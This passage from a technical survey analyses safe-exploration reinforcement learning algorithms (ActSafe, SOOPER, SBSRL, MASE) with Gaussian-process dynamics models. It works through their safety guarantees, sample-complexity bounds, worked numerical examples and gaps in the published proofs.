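However, the distance grows quickly as the actions change. With ten steps, λ = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, changing every action by $e$ gives a distance of $1{,}010\,e$. If the worst plausible cost of π′ is 0.5 below the budget, ActSafe can certify only policies whose actions differ from those of π′ by less than 0.0005. Changing every action by 0.1 would then take about 200 expansions.

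The agent also can't compute $D$ exactly, because its expectation is over trajectories in the real environment, which the agent doesn't know. The agent could instead use the largest distance under any plausible model, which would be safe but would slow expansion further.

### Optimistic about information, pessimistic about cost

In each episode of the expansion stage, ActSafe chooses

$$(\pi_n,f_n)=\arg\max_{\pi\in S_n,\;f\in\mathcal M_n}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\rVert\right].$$

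ActSafe uses the length $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ as an intrinsic reward. It certifies a policy as safe under the plausible model that gives it the highest cost, but ranks it under the one that gives it the most uncertainty. It has no separate group of expanders, so it may run any policy in the safe set.

After $n^*$ episodes, ActSafe switches to the task reward. The theorem concerns the policy in $S_n$ whose reward under the worst plausible model is highest. This cautious estimate is needed, as in SafeOpt's final recommendation, because $S_n$ may contain newly certified policies whose reward is still very uncertain. MVR could recommend the point with the highest mean prediction because its uncertainty was small everywhere by the end of its exploration.

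### The theorem

The theorem assumes the agent knows the reward and cost functions, so only the dynamics are unknown. Each component of $f$ must have an RKHS norm no larger than a known bound $B$, and the noise must be Gaussian. The safe seed $S_0$ must contain at least one policy with an expected cost of at most $d$.

The seed needs no margin below the budget for ActSafe to be safe, but it needs one to expand. Starting from $\mathcal R_0^\varepsilon=S_0$, the reachable safe set grows by the rule

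$$\mathcal R_H^\varepsilon=\mathcal R_{H-1}^\varepsilon\cup\{\pi: J_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d-\varepsilon\text{ for some }\pi'\in\mathcal R_{H-1}^\varepsilon\}.$$

If every seed policy costs more than $d-\varepsilon$, the reachable set is just the seed.

As and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. With the same probability, the recommended policy's expected reward is within ε of the best in $\mathcal R_H^\varepsilon$ after $n^*$ episodes, where $n^*$ is the smallest number with

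$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4}\ge\frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4\,G}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constants are

$$C=\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\max\{C_{\max},R_{\max},\sigma_0\}}{\lambda},\qquad G=\frac{d_s\,\sigma_0^2}{\log(1+\sigma_0^2/\lambda^2)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward for a single step and $\sigma_0$ is the model's standard deviation before any data. The main text of the paper leaves out the division by λ in $C$, but the proof uses it. For λ = 0.1, this makes the bound 10,000 times larger.

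Suppose there are two state variables, ten steps per episode and ten expansions, with λ = 0.1 and the remaining constants equal to 1. Let ε be 1, a tenth of the highest possible total reward. Even if γ stayed at 10 and β at 6.3, the theorem would require more than $10^{16}$ episodes. Like the bound for RF-Express, this bound is useful for showing how the required number of episodes scales, not for planning an experiment.

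### From errors in the model to errors in cost

The proof needs to know how wrong a predicted cost can be if the model is slightly wrong at every step. Results of this kind are called simulation lemmas. For every plausible model $f$, the one for ActSafe gives

$$|J_c(\pi,f)-J_c(\pi)|\le T\,C_{\max}\,\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,\pi(s_t))\rVert}{\lambda}\right].$$

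The proof replaces the real dynamics with the model one step at a time. The robot follows the real dynamics up to step $t$, and the proof then compares a single step under the real dynamics with a single step under $f$. The next state is Gaussian with the same spread in both cases, but the centres differ. If the centres are close compared with λ, the two distributions mostly overlap, so the expected cost of the remaining steps is nearly the same. That cost lies between 0 and $TC_{\max}$, so the difference is at most $TC_{\max}$ times the distance between the centres divided by λ. Summing these differences over the $T$ steps gives the lemma.

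The expectation is over trajectories in the real environment. A policy's predicted cost can therefore be accurate even if the model has no data on states the policy never visits.

The lemma still requires very accurate predictions. With ten steps, λ = 0.1 and $C_{\max}=1$, it allows an error of 0.5 in the total cost when every predicted next state is off by just 0.0005. The bound also gets worse as the noise decreases, because the two distributions then overlap less, whereas in a bandit less noise makes learning easier.

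The factor $1+\sqrt{d_s}$ is larger than necessary. The true dynamics and the plausible model each lie within $\beta\lVert\sigma\rVert$ of the mean prediction, so they are at most $2\beta\lVert\sigma\rVert$ apart, regardless of the state dimension. With nine state variables, using 2 instead of $1+\sqrt 9=4$ would make $C^4$ 16 times smaller.

### The averaging argument for policies

Let $S_n$ be the safe set at episode $n$. In each of the next $N$ episodes, let the target be the policy in the current safe set with the most expected uncertainty in the real environment. Because the uncertainty σ never rises and the safe set never shrinks, no policy in $S_n$ ends with more expected uncertainty than the targets had on average. The MVR proof uses the same argument, with points instead of policies.

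Identifying the target requires the true dynamics, so ActSafe instead runs a policy chosen under an optimistic model. This policy's planned uncertainty is at least as high as the target's real uncertainty, because the planner could have chosen the target together with the true dynamics. But when ActSafe runs the policy, it may encounter less uncertainty than planned. The simulation lemma, with $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ in place of the cost, limits this shortfall, so the target's uncertainty is at most about $TC\beta$ times the uncertainty that ActSafe encounters.

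The information gain limits the total uncertainty ActSafe can encounter. Up to constants, the squared uncertainties over N episodes add up to at most $TG\gamma$. The factor $T$ arises because, as in the OPAX example, all the measurements in an episode may be at nearly the same place. One way to obtain the bound is to apply the bandit limit to the most uncertain step of each of the N episodes and multiply by $T$.

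Converting squared uncertainties into uncertainties over $NT$ steps, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, adds a factor of $\sqrt{NT}$. The result is

$$\max_{\pi\in S_n}\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\sigma(s_t,\pi(s_t))\rVert\right]\lesssim T^2\,C\,\beta\,\sqrt{\frac{G\,\gamma}{N}}.$$

The printed proof skips a step. The information gain limits the uncertainty at states the agent visited, but the argument uses the expected uncertainty of each policy before it runs. These can differ because the agent could, by chance, keep missing the uncertain states. A standard concentration inequality should supply the missing step by adding a term of order $\log(1/\delta)$ to γ.

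### Counting the expansions

By the simulation lemma, multiplying the last bound by $TC\beta$ limits the error in any predicted cost or reward for policies in $S_n$. This error is at most ε once

$$N\ge\frac{T^6\,C^4\,G\,\beta^4\,\gamma}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

After that many episodes, ActSafe overestimates the cost of each policy in $S_n$ by at most ε, so it has certified everything that one expansion from $S_n$ can reach. It needs H such stages to cover $\mathcal R_H^\varepsilon$ and one more to learn the rewards there, which gives the factor $H+1$.

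One inequality in this last part of the appendix is reversed, as if γ and β decreased in later episodes. The conclusion still holds, apart from rounding, because all the stages end by episode $n^*$, so γ and β never exceed their values at that episode.

SafeOpt's bound has the factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$ because its averaging argument restarts whenever the safe set grows. ActSafe's argument doesn't need to restart, because ActSafe runs a newly certified policy only if that policy's planned uncertainty is at least as high as that of every older policy. The same reasoning would apply to a version of SafeOpt that always measured the most uncertain point in the whole safe set, and would reduce the factor in the earlier example on a line from 311 to about 12. But a better bound doesn't necessarily mean faster exploration, since a rule of this kind did much worse than SafeMDP on the Mars terrain.

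If there is no safety constraint, every policy belongs to the seed and H is 0. $H+1$ is therefore the only factor that the safety constraint adds directly in this theorem. All the other factors come from learning unknown dynamics. ActSafe's bound scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is better than OPAX's $1/\varepsilon^4$, because OPAX's proof bounds the variance and then takes a square root, whereas ActSafe's intrinsic reward is the standard deviation itself.

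### Where the sixth power of the horizon comes from

ActSafe doesn't break down the factors in its bound, but they can be worked out from the appendix. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of episodes, so each factor in the error appears squared in the number of episodes needed.

| Source | Factor in the error | Factor in the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Turning model error into cost or reward error | $TC\beta$ | $T^2C^2\beta^2$ |
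| Planning exploration with an imperfect model | $TC\beta$ | $T^2C^2\beta^2$ |
| Adding up uncertainty over $T$ steps | $\sqrt T$ | $T$ |
| Updating σ only between episodes | $\sqrt T$ | $T$ |
| Information still to be learned | $\sqrt{G\gamma/N}$ | $G\gamma$ |

The powers of $T$ multiply to $T^6$, so if everything else stays the same, a robot with episodes twice as long needs $2^6=64$ times as many episodes. If ε also doubles, which is reasonable when the total reward doubles, the increase is only 16-fold. The main term in the distance $D$ grows like $T^2$, so with the same margin below the budget, the same change in policy takes about four times as many expansions. This raises the factor from 64 to about 256. Longer episodes also contain more measurements, which increases β.

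### Comparison with the bandit rate

MVR needs only about $\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ measurements, up to logarithms, because it has no planning error and can use the narrow width.

ActSafe can't use the narrow width because the agent's past observations determine the safe set and the plausible models, and therefore the next policy. Even with a fixed policy, the states the agent reaches depend on noise. With the adaptive width, $\beta^2$ is of order $\gamma$, so ActSafe's $\beta^4\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ becomes $\gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$. If $\gamma$ is 30, that is 900 times the bandit figure, before counting $T^6$ and the other constants.

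For Matérn kernels, the difference can determine whether the bound applies. Let $d_z$ be the number of inputs to the unknown function, which for a robot is the number of state variables plus the number of controls. Then γ grows like $N^{d_z/(2\nu+d_z)}$, so $N/\gamma^3$ grows without limit only if $\nu>d_z$. The table compares the rates, omitting logarithms, the horizon and the number of expansions. The last column is for a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and two inputs.

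| Method | Measurements or episodes | Condition for Matérn kernels | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVR | $\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ | none | 7 times |
| SafeOpt | $\gamma^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $\nu>d_z/2$ | 25 times |
| ActSafe | $\gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $\nu>d_z$ | 16,000 times |
| OPAX, later tasks | $\gamma^4/\varepsilon^4$ | $\nu>3d_z/2$ | no finite bound |

The smallest realistic case has two inputs, one state variable and one control. With a second state variable, ν = 2.5 no longer satisfies ActSafe's condition. Smoother kernels avoid the problem, and ActSafe's bound is finite in any dimension with the squared exponential kernel.

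### Which of the extra factors are avoidable

The extra $\beta^2$ from planning may be avoidable. The proof bounds the total uncertainty in an episode only by $T\sigma_0$, even after the agent has learned a lot, which makes the planning error large. Instead, the intrinsic reward for a step could be $TC\beta\lVert\sigma\rVert$, the possible cost or reward error from that step, and the planner could cap the total from any state onwards at the largest total cost or reward an episode can have, as RF-Express caps its own uncertainty estimate. The capped total would still bound the error, since a prediction can't be wrong by more than the cap.

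By the simulation lemma, the planning error is then no larger than the total intrinsic reward on the real trajectory. The proof no longer has to multiply by $TC\beta$ a second time, and each stage takes about

$$N\approx\frac{T^4\,C^2\,G\,\beta^2\,\gamma}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. This is an inference from the appendix, not a result that As and colleagues state. If it is right, the rate in γ and ε would be the same as SafeOpt's, and doubling the horizon would cost 16 times as many episodes instead of 64. In the numerical example, the bound would fall from over $10^{16}$ episodes to roughly $10^{10}$.

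The remaining extra γ comes from the adaptive width. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid it when there is no safety constraint. The paper first considers an agent that can start from any state, for example in a computer game. This agent can measure the most uncertain state and action directly, as MVR does. Its choices don't depend on the next states it has observed, so the narrow width applies.

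When the agent has to travel to a state to measure it, the method treats each step of the episode as a separate learning problem with its own data. In an episode devoted to step 5, for example, the agent tries to reach the state and action that are most uncertain at that step, and it records only the transition that happens there. Its observations from earlier steps affect where it goes, but the outcomes recorded for step 5 never affect which measurements it takes at step 5. The narrow width therefore still applies, and the agent needs only $T$ times as many episodes as one that can start anywhere.

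For a Matérn kernel, the resulting number of episodes is

$$\tilde O\left(T\Big(\frac{T^3}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2+d_z/\nu}\right).$$

The power of $1/\varepsilon$ in the bound matches the bandit lower bound of Scarlett and colleagues, so unknown dynamics alone don't force a worse dependence on $\varepsilon$ than in a bandit. The bound still grows quickly with the horizon $T$, like $T^7$ even for a very smooth kernel. The theorem's condition, as printed, contains a term that increases with the number of episodes $N$, so no finite $N could satisfy it. The simplified rate given afterwards suggests that this term should be divided by $N$.

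Kayal and colleagues tested the method in small environments with ten steps and 100 states, averaging 80 runs for each of three kernels. The agent that could start anywhere did best. The method that discards transitions beat an earlier algorithm with adaptive sampling. However, a simple heuristic that took the most uncertain action in each state it visited often did nearly as well, so selecting data carefully may matter more for the proof than for performance.

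Their method doesn't directly apply to safe exploration. A policy's total cost depends on the transitions at every step, so the outcomes recorded for step 5 would help determine which policies are safe, and therefore what the agent measures next at step 5. An agent might avoid this dependence by keeping the safe set fixed during each of ActSafe's $H+1$ stages and using only the data from that stage, much as phased elimination does in bandits, but this would need its own proof.

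### What the theorem leaves open

The reward guarantee covers only simple regret. The exploring policies are chosen without regard to the task, so each of the first $n^*$ episodes may earn no reward, and the cumulative regret can grow linearly throughout the expansion stage.

The guarantee also compares the final policy only with policies in the reachable safe set, which can be much smaller than the set of safe policies. Suppose a robot moves forward at a constant speed, controls only its sideways movement, and has to pass a pillar. The seed policy passes on the left. Passing on the right would be safe and faster, but every gradual change from one route to the other includes policies that hit the pillar. Under ActSafe's definition, $S_n$ can't expand past these unsafe policies to include the route on the right, even if the model is accurate enough to predict that this route is safe. SWEET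 could get past them by mixing policies, but ActSafe doesn't use mixtures.

They acknowledge that the algorithm in the theorem is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions. An agent would have to keep track of an infinite set of policies and search over all plausible dynamics. Their practical version drops the distance $D$ and allows any policy whose worst cost, under the current confidence intervals, is within the budget:

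$$\hat S_n=\{\pi:\max_{f\in\mathcal Q_n}J_c(\pi,f)\le d\}.$$

Here $\mathcal Q_n$ is the set of all functions within the current intervals, including those that fall outside earlier ones. If the intervals are valid, every policy in $\hat S_n$ is safe, because $\mathcal Q_n$ contains the true dynamics.

$\hat S_n$ is not always a subset of $S_n$, although the paper describes it as one. With an accurate model, the route to the right of the pillar is in $\hat S_n$ but not in $S_n$. In this respect the practical version is better than the one in the theorem, because it can cross gaps between safe policies.

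$\hat S_n$ may also be empty at the start, even though the user knows that the seed policy is safe, because a model with little data may still allow dynamics under which that policy collides. The agent then has to run the seed policy until the intervals are narrow enough, as SWEET does with its baseline. The proof that ActSafe explores the whole reachable set applies only to $S_n$, so the practical version has no such guarantee. The safety guarantee also requires the exact worst case over $\mathcal Q_n$, which the experiments only approximate.

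## Combining uncertainty with reward: SOOPER and SBSRL

During its expansion phase, ActSafe chooses policies only by their uncertainty, so a delivery robot could go thousands of runs without delivering anything. Two algorithms from 2026, SOOPER and SBSRL, use the task reward from the first episode onward. SOOPER adds uncertainty to the reward as a bonus, while SBSRL maximizes the predicted reward but requires each run to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. For safety, SOOPER switches to a cautious policy when the predicted cost reaches the budget, and SBSRL checks every policy in many simulated versions of the environment.

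### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts from a prior policy that meets the cost budget under every model plausible before learning begins. This policy might come from a simulator or old data, and it may be slow as long as it is safe. The task has no fixed end, so SOOPER weights a cost or reward $t$ steps into a run by $\eta^t$, where $\eta$ is the discount factor.

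At each step, an exploring policy proposes an action $a$ in the current state $s$. The agent forecasts the cost of taking this action and then leaving the rest of the run to the prior policy:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\eta^t\Big(c(s_t,a_t)+w_c\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big)\right].$$

The expectation is over runs in the model's mean prediction. The term with σ makes the forecast pessimistic, because it adds the largest error that the model could be making. The simulation lemma gives a sufficient weight,

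$$w_c=\bar C\,\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\lambda},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the bound on the kernel. This replaces ActSafe's search for the worst plausible model with an ordinary cost prediction.

The agent takes the proposed action at step $t$ if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\eta^i c(s_i,a_i)+\eta^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Otherwise the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 1, η is 0.9 and the robot has accumulated a cost of 0.2 over its first five steps. The weight $\eta^5$ is 0.59, so a forecast of 1.2 gives a total of 0.91 and the robot may go ahead. A forecast of 1.5 gives 1.09, which is over the budget, so the prior policy takes control. The safety proof requires the prior policy to keep control for the rest of the run, although the printed algorithm repeats the test at every step.

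The weight used in the proof is very conservative. With one state variable, λ = 0.1, β = 6.3 and $\bar C=1$, $w_c$ is about 1,130. Even if the prior policy incurs no cost, σ must average less than 0.00009 along its route before the forecast drops below a budget of 1. That takes over a million readings of each place on the route, and until then the prior policy controls every run.

### A gap in the safety proof

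According to the proof, the robot can always hand over within the budget after an allowed action. If the forecast was below the budget, the cost of handing over at the next step is also below it, on average over all the states the robot might reach. But whether a handover happens depends on which state the robot reaches, and the proof doesn't account for this.

Suppose the budget is 1, the model is exact and discounting is negligible. The prior policy would incur no cost if run from the start. The exploring policy proposes an action after which the prior policy would incur a cost of 1.8 with probability one half and no cost otherwise. The forecast is 0.9, so the rule allows the action. If the costly outcome occurs, the prior policy takes over and the run's total cost is 1.8. Otherwise, the forecast falls back to zero, so the rule allows a second action with a certain cost of 0.99. The average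 cost is about 1.4, which exceeds the budget.

The problem is that lucky runs can use up the budget they have left, while unlucky runs still exceed theirs. It disappears if the outcomes of actions are nearly certain. With an exact model, the agent could also avoid it by subtracting each action's expected extra cost, relative to the prior policy, from the run's budget and never adding any back, whatever the outcome. In the example, the first action would use up 0.9 of the budget, leaving at most 0.1 for the second, and the average cost would be 0.95.

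### Planning runs that end at the handover

SOOPER trains the exploring policy in its learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would call the prior policy. At that point the agent receives a single final reward, equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there:

$$\underline V_r(s)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F_n}\mathbb E_f\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\eta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

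Here $\mathcal F_n$ is the set of plausible models, and the prior policy chooses the actions. In earlier methods that end runs early, the user tuned the final reward. Basing it on the prior policy gives the agent a reason to avoid the handover exactly when it can earn more on its own. If the prior policy would earn 4 from the current position and a safe shortcut would earn 7, the exploring policy learns to take the shortcut carefully enough to avoid the handover.

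The planning problem has no separate cost constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. The simulated run stops wherever the rule would intervene, while the real run continues under the prior policy and earns at least the pessimistic estimate. A policy's real reward is therefore never lower than its reward in this planning problem under the same dynamics.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) had used a similar construction in its MASE algorithm. Its constraint limits the cost of each step, and the limit may change during a run. For example, setting the limit to the remaining budget keeps every run's total cost within budget, which is stricter than SOOPER's limit on the average total cost. In each state, MASE allows only actions whose predicted cost plus uncertainty is within the limit. If there are none, it makes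 an emergency stop, which returns the agent to its starting state.

MASE then penalizes the action that led to the emergency stop. The penalty is a constant $k$ divided by the smallest uncertainty about the cost of any action in the new state. With $k=1$, an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a penalty of only 2, because a safe action may well have existed, while an uncertainty of 0.01, when the danger is almost certain, gives a penalty of 100. MASE recomputes old penalties as the uncertainty shrinks. Wachi and colleagues proved that once the cost estimates are accurate enough and $k$ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any reward the agent could gain by relying on the stop. The best policy for the penalized problem is then also the best for the original one.

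The emergency stop has to work from every state. A slow warehouse robot can brake and wait for someone to carry it back, but a drone can't stop in mid-air. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can be too expensive in hazardous places. Wendl and colleagues criticize assuming such a stop as restrictive, because the action can effectively "stop time". Instead of an emergency stop, SOOPER needs a prior policy that can take over, which is a weaker but still demanding requirement.

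### One bonus with two purposes

SOOPER's exploring policy maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{\pi,\mu_n}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\eta^t\Big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+(w_{\text{explore}}+w_{\text{expand}})\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big)\right],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the planning problem. The exploration weight compensates for errors in predicted reward, so that a promising policy doesn't lose merely because the model underestimates it. It comes from the simulation lemma:

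$$w_{\text{explore}}=\frac{6\,\bar R\,\eta\,(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{(1-\eta)\,\lambda}.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the counterpart of $\bar C$ for rewards.

The expansion weight covers a different loss. Even if the agent already knew the best policy, the switching rule might interrupt it because the cost forecast was too pessimistic. The weight has to be large enough for the agent to remove this pessimism:

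$$w_{\text{expand}}=3\left(L_r+\frac{\bar R L_f\,\eta}{\lambda(1-\eta)}\right)\frac{D\,K}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{(2+w_c)^2\,w_c}{\delta_c}.$$

The factor in large brackets converts a change of action into a loss of reward, using Lipschitz constants for the reward and the dynamics. $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions. The margin $\delta_c$ is the smallest expected budget left if the best policy handed over to the prior policy at any point. If this margin is large compared with the uncertainty in the forecast, an unnecessary handover is unlikely.

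The factor $K$ solves a problem that doesn't arise in bandits. If the rule rejects an action, the robot doesn't take it and learns nothing about where it leads. The proof therefore requires the prior policy to try such actions itself from time to time. It assumes that the prior policy adds Gaussian randomness with standard deviation $\sigma_a$ to its actions, and that the best policy's action density never exceeds $p_{\max}$. The best policy can then be at most $K$ times as likely as the prior policy to take any action, where

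$$K=p_{\max}(2\pi\sigma_a^2)^{d_a/2}\exp\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

and $d_a$ is the number of controls. For one control between −1 and 1, with $p_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_a=0.5$, $K$ is about 3,700. For $\sigma_a=0.1$ it is above $10^{86}$. A prior policy that behaves almost predictably makes the guarantee meaningless in practice, even if it is perfectly safe.

In the earlier numerical example, with $\sigma_a=0.5$, $\delta_c=0.1$ and the remaining constants equal to 1, the exploration weight is about 6,800 and the expansion weight about $3\times10^{17}$. No run can earn a total reward above 10, so with its proven weights SOOPER would choose policies almost entirely by their uncertainty for any realistic number of episodes. It combines reward and uncertainty in practice only if the user picks a much smaller weight. The user can't compute the proven weight because $\delta_c$ depends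 on the unknown best policy. Both weights multiply the same σ, so only their sum matters and the user has one number to tune.

### The regret bound and the smoothness it needs

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER's cumulative regret over N episodes satisfies

$$R_N=O\big(\gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt N\big).$$

The subscript is $N\log N$ because the episodes gradually get longer. With η = 0.9, the thousandth episode lasts about 66 steps. The regret counts every episode, including those that the prior policy finishes, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy recommended at the end.

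The exponent 7/2 comes from multiplying two factors. The total uncertainty the agent encounters over N episodes grows like $\sqrt{N\gamma}$, as in the bandit proofs. Each episode's regret is at most its uncertainty times a multiplier whose largest term is the square of the expansion weight. That weight grows like $\beta^3$, so its square grows like $\beta^6$, or $\gamma^3$ with the adaptive width. Multiplying $\gamma^3$ by $\sqrt{N\gamma}$ gives the $\gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$ bound.

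The bound is useful only if it grows more slowly than N. For a Matérn kernel with $d_z$ inputs, the growth rate of γ turns this into the condition

$$\frac72\cdot\frac{d_z}{2\nu+d_z}+\frac12<1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 7d_z<2\nu+d_z\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\nu>3d_z.$$

With two inputs, ν must be above 6. For a race car with seven state variables and two controls, it must be above 27. The common choice ν = 2.5 is too small for any number of inputs. ActSafe only required $\nu>d_z$, so SOOPER's stronger kind of guarantee applies to a much smaller class of functions.

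With the squared exponential kernel, the bound is sublinear in any dimension, but only for very large N. For two inputs, γ grows like $(\log N)^3$, so the average regret per episode is at most a constant multiple of $(\log N)^{10.5}/\sqrt N$, which rises until N is about 1.3 billion and then falls.

The exponent can probably be lowered. The appendix uses the expansion weight to bound the difference in uncertainty between a run in the model and a run in the real environment, but the simulation lemma gives a bound with the exploration weight, which grows only like β. Using the exploration weight would make the multiplier of order $\beta^4$ instead of $\beta^6$, which would reduce the regret to $\gamma^{5/2}\sqrt N$ and weaken the condition to $\nu>2d_z$. This is an inference from the appendix, and Wendl and colleagues do not state it.

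The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's. This assumption may fail for a policy trained only on familiar routes. Suppose the fastest delivery route goes through a narrow aisle, and the prior policy tends to hit the shelves there. The forecast then rises as the robot approaches the aisle, and the prior policy takes over even if the exploring policy could drive through safely. Wendl and colleagues note that in such cases SOOPER converges to the best policy among those that can safely hand over to the prior policy at any time.

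This limit differs from ActSafe's because SOOPER doesn't have to change its policy gradually. In the earlier pillar example, it can learn the route on the right if the prior policy can continue safely from there.

### SBSRL: a minimum amount of uncertainty

Vignola and colleagues presented SBSRL, short for sampling-based safe reinforcement learning, at the ICML conference in 2026. They argue that bonuses are hard to tune and may send the agent into regions that don't matter for the task. SBSRL instead treats information as a requirement. Let $U_n(\pi)$ be the total uncertainty that policy π is expected to pass through in the current mean model:

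$$U_n(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi,\mu_n}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right].$$

In each episode, SBSRL runs the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_n}\;J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_n(\pi)\ge\theta_n.$$

Here $\Pi_n$ is the current set of safe policies, $J_r(\pi,\mu_n)$ is the predicted reward and $\theta_n$ is the minimum.

Suppose the minimum uncertainty is 0.5. The usual delivery route has a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 0.8. A detour through an unexplored aisle has a predicted reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 2. The robot takes the usual route, as it would without the requirement, because that route has the highest predicted reward and meets the minimum. Once repeated runs have reduced the route's uncertainty to, say, 0.4, the robot must pick the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that still meet the minimum. It might make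 the same delivery with a short look into the aisle, for a predicted reward of 8.5 and an uncertainty of 0.6.

### When learning can stop

Eventually, every safe policy in $\Pi_n$ may have an uncertainty below the minimum $\theta_n$, which limits how wrong the model can be about any of them. By the simulation lemma, the error in a policy's predicted reward is at most $G\,T\,(\beta_n/\lambda)\,U_n(\pi)$, where $G$ is the larger of the highest reward and the highest cost per step.

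Vignola and colleagues set the minimum to

$$\theta_n=\frac{\varepsilon\,\lambda}{2\,G\,T\,\beta_n},$$

so the error in any predicted reward is below ε/2. SBSRL then drops the uncertainty requirement and recommends the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. By the same argument as for simple regret in a bandit, this policy is within ε of the best one in $\Pi_n$.

Infeasibility is a valid proof only if the robot always has a safe policy available. The prior knowledge guarantees this as long as the confidence intervals hold. The seed policies are safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and all models that remain plausible later belong to that initial set, so the seed policies always remain in $\Pi_n$.

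The error in predicted cost is also small when SBSRL stops, so $\Pi_n$ wrongly excludes a policy only if its cost is close to the budget or its outcome is still uncertain. The proof rules out the second possibility for any policy that is connected to an initially safe one by a continuous path of safe policies, each with enough margin. The outcome of a policy just outside $\Pi_n$ is almost as certain as that of its neighbour just inside, so the boundary can't lie in the middle of such a path. Like ActSafe's theorem, this one doesn't guarantee finding the route on the other side of the pillar, but SBSRL can still find it because it may run any policy that passes its safety check.

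The number of episodes follows from counting. In each episode before SBSRL stops, the planned uncertainty is at least $\theta_n$. As in ActSafe's proof, the real run may fall short of this by a factor of order $T\beta$, and the total over all runs grows only like $\sqrt{N\gamma}$. The agent therefore can't keep collecting the minimum forever. SBSRL stops at the latest after the smallest number of episodes with

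$$N\ge C\,\frac{\gamma_{NT}^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The constant $C$ contains a factor of $T^6$. The bound has the same rate as ActSafe's in γ, ε and the horizon, with the same condition $\nu>d_z$ for Matérn kernels. But it doesn't have the factor $H+1$ for the number of times the safe set has to expand, because newly certified policies don't restart the count. The same counting would probably improve ActSafe's bound. If ActSafe stopped when the uncertainty of its most uncertain safe policy fell below a threshold, the expansions would add about $H$ episodes to the bound instead of multiplying it.

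This proof only requires the agent to run a policy whose uncertainty is above the threshold, not the most uncertain one, much as GoOSE could visit uncertain states in any order. SBSRL uses this freedom to earn reward while it learns. It has no bound on cumulative regret, though, because the policy with the highest predicted reward may perform poorly in the real environment.

### Safety from sampled models

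To check safety, SBSRL draws M random functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts. Each function is a complete set of dynamics, a possible version of the warehouse. A policy belongs to $\Pi_n$ if its expected cost is low enough in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{d_s}\,T^2C_{\max}}{\lambda}\qquad\text{for }m=1,\dots,M.$$

Every policy in $\Pi_n$ is safe if at least one sampled function is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere and in each state variable. By the simulation lemma, a policy's real cost then differs from its cost in that sample by at most the amount the formula subtracts from the budget. The agent doesn't need to know which sample this is.

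As data arrives, SBSRL clips the samples to the current confidence intervals. If the intervals are valid, clipping never moves a sample farther from the true dynamics, so a sample that starts close stays close. Safety then holds in all episodes with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where one δ accounts for the chance that the intervals are invalid and the other for the chance that no sample is close.

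The required M depends on how likely a random draw is to land near the truth. Write $\exp(-\varphi(\zeta))$ for the probability that one sampled component stays within ζ of its prior mean everywhere. The number φ is called the small-ball exponent, and it grows as ζ shrinks. If a component of the true dynamics deviates from the prior mean by a function of norm at most B, the probability of landing within ζ of it is at least $\exp(-B^2/2-\varphi(\zeta))$. All $d_s$ components have to be close at once, so their probabilities multiply. The chance that all M samples miss is then at most δ if

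$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log\Big(1-\exp\big(-d_s(\tfrac12B^2+\varphi(\zeta))\big)\Big)}.$$

For B = 1, φ = 5 and δ = 0.05, a system with one state variable needs about 730 samples (M), and a system with four needs about $10^{10}$. A weaker prior model (larger B) also increases M. With one state variable, M rises to about 3,300 for B = 2 and to about 120 million for B = 5.

An exponent of 5 is optimistic, too. The amount that SBSRL subtracts from the budget must be smaller than the margin of the initial safe policies. With a margin of 0.5, ten steps per episode, λ = 0.1 and $C_{\max}=1$, ζ must be below 0.0005. A Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 falls that close to its mean only about once in 2,500 draws. If the environment contains ten places where the dynamics are unrelated, the exponent φ is at least 78, and the formula requires more than $10^{34}$ samples even for one state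 variable.

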